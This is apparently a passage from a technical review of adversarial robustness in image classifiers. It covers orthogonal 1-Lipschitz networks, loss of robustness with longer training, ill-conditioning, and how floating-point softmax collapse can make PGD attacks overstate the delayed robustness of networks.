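| 0.1 | 76.8 | 61.7 |

Both networks had the same architecture and the same kind of starting weights, so the loss function alone accounts for the difference. To certify an image at this radius, the correct score must lead the others by $\sqrt2\times0.14$, or 0.20. With $t=0$ the loss ignores the size of the scores, and training has no reason to produce leads that large. With $t=0.1$, tiny scores stay tiny after the division, and training has to increase them. (A certified accuracy of zero does not mean that attacks would succeed on every image, only that this method could prove nothing.)

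These results limit how much the starting weights can matter. In the same paper, an ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 94 per cent, and a specialised 1-Lipschitz network had a certified accuracy of 62 per cent. The shared architecture, initialised with orthogonal weights, came within about one percentage point of each figure. Near-identity weights may therefore make certified training faster or more reliable without being necessary for a good result.

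### Orthogonal weights serve both aims

Orthogonal layers preserve the lengths of signals, gradients and perturbations, so they avoid the conflict between trainability and sensitivity, at least for changes measured by Euclidean distance. ReLU does not preserve these lengths because it sets negative values to zero, so the network needs a different activation function, such as MaxMin, which sorts pairs of values by size.

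Orthogonal starting weights drift away from this state during ordinary training. Xu, Li and Li (2022), in *LOT*, keep a convolutional network there by computing each layer from an unrestricted matrix $V$ as

$$W=(VV^\top)^{-1/2}\,V.$$

This $W$ is orthogonal whenever $V$ is square and invertible, and rescaling $V$ does not change $W$. Xu and colleagues use a version of the formula for convolutions, and the resulting layers take more time and memory to train than ordinary ones.

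Although these networks preserve gradients, the loss was very uneven as a function of $V$, and deep networks had difficulty converging. Xu and colleagues therefore initialised $V$ to the identity in most layers and averaged each intermediate layer's output with its input, which keeps the layer 1-Lipschitz. In a 20-layer network, the averaging raised certified accuracy from 62.1 to 63.5 per cent.

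The next table gives CIFAR-10 results for their method and for SOC, an earlier way of making convolutions orthogonal. Certified accuracy is for Euclidean changes of up to 36/255. The last column gives accuracy under a PGD attack that changes each pixel by up to 8/255.

| Method and depth | Clean | Certified | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOT, 5 layers | 76.3 | 62.1 | 27.2 |
| LOT, 20 layers | 77.1 | 64.3 | 29.5 |
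| LOT, 40 layers | 76.8 | 63.5 | 28.7 |
| SOC, 5 layers | 75.3 | 60.4 | 27.2 |
| SOC, 20 layers | 76.3 | 62.6 | 26.2 |
| SOC, 40 layers | 72.6 | 59.0 | 11.7 |

With LOT, making the network eight times as deep did not reduce its accuracy or robustness. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that keeping signals and gradients at a steady size makes deep networks more fragile. However, SOC's results got worse at 40 layers, so orthogonality does not guarantee good results at every depth. How a method enforces it also matters.

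The main drawback is lower clean accuracy, about 16 points below the 93 to 94 per cent reached by networks trained only for accuracy. Protection against one kind of input change also transfers poorly to another. The LOT networks were about 29 per cent accurate under PGD at 8/255, whereas the adversarially trained baseline of Shaeiri and colleagues reached 53 per cent at that size.

Optimisation difficulty does not seem to cause the lost accuracy. Prach and Lampert found that a 1-Lipschitz network could certify 93 per cent of its CIFAR-10 training images but only 62 per cent of the test images. The same kind of network reached 93.2 per cent test accuracy when trained with a loss that did not require large margins, so the Lipschitz constraint alone does not explain the lost accuracy either.

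They suggest that robust classification needs more data because a robust network, unlike an ordinary one, cannot rely on fragile features. When they removed the 512 principal components with the most variance from CIFAR-10, only 2 per cent of the variance remained. An ordinary network classified 85 per cent of the test images correctly, while a 1-Lipschitz network could certify only 9 per cent of images, even in the training set. Each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

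## Whether better or longer optimisation reduces robustness

If easy optimisation itself reduced robustness, networks should become less robust the longer they train, and a more efficient optimiser should reduce robustness further. One set of experiments on CIFAR-10 shows such a decline. In others, robustness rises long after accuracy has levelled off, but at least part of that rise comes from attacks that stopped working.

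### A decline late in training

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tracked robustness during training in convolutional networks with eight batch-normalised layers. They used CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 pixels per side. Their PGD attack could change each pixel by at most 0.08 per cent of its range, or about a fifth of one grey level.

The loss on the training images fell almost throughout. On the test images, the cross-entropy loss reached its minimum after 40 to 50 epochs and then rose steeply, although the error rate kept falling. The error rate under attack rose along with the test loss. The researchers compared the 20 epochs with the lowest test loss to the last 20 epochs, and found that the extra training had slightly improved accuracy and severely damaged robustness. They show the size of the damage only in graphs. (Their introduction puts the turning point at the minimum of the training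 loss, but the graphs show that it is the minimum of the test loss.)

The test loss could be rising mostly because cross-entropy training keeps enlarging the network's scores, which increases the loss on the few test images it gets wrong. But larger scores tend to weaken PGD, so they can't explain the rise in errors under attack, and the drop in robustness is probably real.

The loss of robustness with longer training looks more like overfitting than a consequence of easy optimisation. Input gradients grew on the test images but shrank on the training images. Some of that decrease is automatic, because the loss gradient shrinks as the predicted probability of the correct class approaches 1. The steep rise in test loss also occurred only with little or no adversarial training. Stopping at the minimum of the test loss avoids most of the damage and loses little accuracy, much as Ennadir and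 colleagues found with graph networks.

### Why ordinary training might stop too early

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, argue instead that ordinary training leaves networks vulnerable because it stops before reaching the robust solution. Their example is distinguishing birds from insects. Most birds have longer wings than most insects, but the largest insects overlap in wing length with the smallest hummingbirds, so only the beak separates the two groups completely.

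To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose the wing feature $x_1$ is spread evenly from $-0.2$ to $1.8$ for birds and from $-1.8$ to $0.2$ for insects. The beak feature $x_2$ is $0.1$ for every bird and $-0.1$ for every insect. A linear classifier predicts "bird" when $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ is positive.

At the start of training, the curvature of the logistic loss along each weight is proportional to the mean square of its feature, which is 0.97 for wings and 0.01 for beaks. Gradient descent uses one learning rate for both weights, and that rate must be small enough not to overshoot the wing weight. Learning the beak weight therefore takes roughly a hundred or more times as many steps as learning the wing weight. A problem with such unequal curvatures is called ill-conditioned.

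When the weights start at zero, the beak weight is an eighth of the wing weight after the first step. Further training gradually raises this ratio, and in the limit the classifier uses only the beak. The table gives the accuracy in per cent at different stages of training, without an attack and under the worst change of each of two Euclidean sizes.

| Ratio $\theta_2/\theta_1$ | Clean | Change of 0.05 | Change of 0.2 |
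|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 91 | 88 | 81 |
| 2 | 100 | 94 | 78 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| beak only | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Clean accuracy reaches 100 per cent at a ratio of 2, but robustness to small changes is still improving. Haldar and colleagues call this an "illusion of convergence", because someone watching only the loss and accuracy might think training had finished.

The last column shows that further convergence can hurt robustness against large attacks, although it helps against small ones. The two groups are only 0.2 apart along the beak feature, so a classifier that relies on it fails against any change larger than 0.1. Early in training, the wing feature protected most animals against much larger changes. Haldar and colleagues restrict their expectation to small, imperceptible changes.

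Their theorems cover logistic regression and two-layer linear networks. If $\sigma_\parallel$ and $\sigma_\perp$ are the standard deviations of the high- and low-variance features within a class, the number of steps needed to learn the low-variance direction grows like

$$\left(\frac{\sigma_\parallel}{\sigma_\perp}\right)^{2}.$$

He, Tsai and Ward found the same dependence on $\sigma_\perp$ for directions that the data barely occupy. However, the proof shows only that this many steps are enough, not that they are all needed. It also leaves out the gap between the classes, which makes a feature easier to learn. In the example, all birds have the same beak value, so $\sigma_\perp$ is zero and the formula gives infinitely many steps. Gradient descent still learns to use the beak.

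The same reasoning offers an explanation of why adversarial training works. Attacks spread the training data out in every direction, including those with little variance, which makes the problem better conditioned. Ordinary training could get a similar benefit from a second-order optimiser such as Newton's method, which replaces the single learning rate with the inverse of the matrix $H$ of second derivatives:

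$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal L .$$

This takes long steps where the loss is flat and short ones where it is steep. The matrix is far too large to invert for a real network, so Haldar and colleagues used KFAC, which approximates it layer by layer with products of much smaller matrices.

### Robustness that kept rising

They trained small convolutional networks on unmodified MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images for 1,000 epochs, with ten runs for each setting. The training loss was close to zero after about 10 epochs, and clean test accuracy levelled off near 100 per cent on MNIST and 95 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. Accuracy under PGD kept rising throughout training, and it rose faster when they combined the Adam optimiser with KFAC. Those networks finished at about 80 per cent on MNIST and 40 per cent on Fashion-MNIST for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Madry and colleagues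 had reported 3.5 per cent for an ordinarily trained MNIST network at that attack size.

On CIFAR-10, training with Adam alone for 4,000 epochs brought accuracy under attack to about 60 per cent at 8/255. The team lacked the computing power to test KFAC there, so the evidence for second-order optimisers comes only from the two simpler datasets. Networks with batch normalisation gained no robustness from longer training on any of the three datasets. All these conclusions also appear in the published version, *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2026).

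The CIFAR-10 figure is suspiciously high. Haldar and colleagues compare it with 47 per cent for an earlier network trained on PGD examples. Their network was trained without attacked images, yet it appears to be 13 percentage points more robust.

### Delayed robustness and its explanation

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, reported a similar late rise and named it delayed robustness. An 18-layer residual network without batch normalisation began to resist PGD on CIFAR-10 after about 10,000 training steps. By 200,000 steps its accuracy under attack was almost as high as its clean accuracy. They regard this as a form of grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

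A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. Humayun and colleagues found that, late in training, the boundaries between these regions moved away from the training images and gathered near the decision boundary. This made the network smoother around the images, which they believe made it more robust.

Van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026), in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, reproduced the effect, but most of the robustness disappeared when they attacked the networks with stronger methods. They traced the late gains to two numerical problems, one for each loss function they used. Their main experiments used a four-layer network of width 200 and 1,000 MNIST images, with attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.06.

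With the squared loss, the problem was Adam. This optimiser keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and another, $v$, of its square. With learning rate $\gamma$, it updates the weight by

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\gamma\,m}{\sqrt v+\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the network has almost fitted its data and a gradient stays at one millionth. With the usual $\delta=10^{-8}$, the step is still 99 per cent of $\gamma$, as if the gradient were large. With $\delta=10^{-4}$, it is only 1 per cent of $\gamma$.

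Over 10 million steps with the usual constant, the loss became very unstable and accuracy deteriorated. Many hidden units died, outputting zero for every training image. Accuracy under PGD rose late in the same run. With the larger constant, the loss was stable and the late rise disappeared. AMSGrad, a version of Adam that divides by the largest $v$ so far and so can't amplify small gradients again, had the same effect.

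The stable AMSGrad run also counts against the geometric explanation, because the number of region boundaries near the training images rose smoothly and then levelled off, whereas it fell in the unstable run. Van den Beemt and colleagues explain less fully why the instability should weaken PGD. One possibility is that dead units pass no gradient back to the image, so the attack can't find changes that would switch them on again.

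### How rounding can disable an attack

With the cross-entropy loss, the problem was softmax collapse, a failure of computer arithmetic when scores become very large. Let $g$ be the correct class's score minus a wrong class's score. The loss calculation adds $e^{-g}$ to 1 for each wrong class. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, the sum rounds to exactly 1 once every $g$ exceeds about 17. When $g$ exceeds about 104, $e^{-g}$ itself rounds to zero.

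When the sum rounds to 1, the correct class no longer contributes to the gradient that PGD follows, so PGD can still use the gradient to raise the other classes' scores but not to lower the correct class's score. When the exponentials themselves become zero, the whole gradient vanishes, which is the failure Croce and Hein described.

Van den Beemt and colleagues showed that long training alone can cause both problems, because the scores keep growing after the network has fitted its training images.

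To attack such a network, they shrink its scores until no two differ by more than 20, and then run PGD. After a million steps of ordinary 32-bit training on the MNIST subset, accuracy was far lower under this attack than under plain PGD. When they trained the network in 64-bit arithmetic, the late gain in accuracy under plain PGD disappeared too.

The results are even clearer on CIFAR-10, where an 18-layer residual network trained on all 50,000 images showed large, sudden gains under plain PGD but kept almost no accuracy under the scaled attack. Switching to 64 bits only delayed the apparent gains, because the skip connections made the scores grow fast enough to exceed the 64-bit limits too. Batch normalisation normally prevents such growth, which would explain why Humayun and colleagues saw no delayed robustness with it.

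Some of the robustness on MNIST may be real, because networks that had gone through unstable training kept a little of it even under the strongest attacks. Van den Beemt and colleagues suggest that these attacks may still have missed some adversarial examples, or that the instability left simpler networks with fewer working units.

In the 64-bit run, accuracy under PGD stayed stable over a million steps, or 200,000 passes over the 1,000 images. In another test, plain stochastic gradient descent ran for 20 million steps with the squared loss and reached a very low training loss, but robustness did not improve late in training. There was no sign in these runs that fitting the data more closely makes a network more robust, or much less so. This evidence is limited because plain PGD could have missed a decline.

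### Do the 2024 results have the same problem?

Van den Beemt and colleagues do not discuss the experiments of Haldar and colleagues, but the set-ups are similar. Both groups used Adam with its default settings, the cross-entropy loss and networks without batch normalisation, and both measured late gains with PGD.

A difference in training length does not remove the concern. The runs of 10 million steps used the squared loss, while softmax collapse appeared within a million steps. With batches of 100 to 1,000 images, 1,000 epochs on MNIST take 60,000 to 600,000 steps, and 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 take 200,000 to 2 million. The residual network of Humayun and colleagues showed its first apparent gains after only 10,000 steps.

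The faster gains with KFAC are also consistent with both explanations. For a loss that falls like $e^{-s}$ as the score $s$ rises, the first and second derivatives are equally large. A Newton step therefore raises the score by about one however small the loss is, whereas plain gradient descent takes exponentially smaller steps as the score rises. KFAC only approximates Newton's method, but it may well have enlarged the scores faster, and PGD would then have failed sooner. The lack of any gain with batch normalisation also fits both explanations. Haldar and colleagues attribute it to the kind of margin that normalised networks learn, but normalisation also limits the growth of the scores.

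Their attack was weak even without rounding errors. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, it took four steps of 2/255, so a pixel could reach the limit only by moving in the same direction at every step. They report no stronger attack.

Their gains may still be real. The scaled attack that defeated the CIFAR-10 residual network allowed changes of 0.06, nearly twice 8/255, and plain convolutional networks may behave differently. Ill-conditioning could also keep real networks from reaching a more robust solution, regardless of the attack results. But the true robust accuracy of these networks could be far lower than their accuracy under PGD. Repeating the tests with scaled scores or AutoAttack would show how much of the improvement is real.
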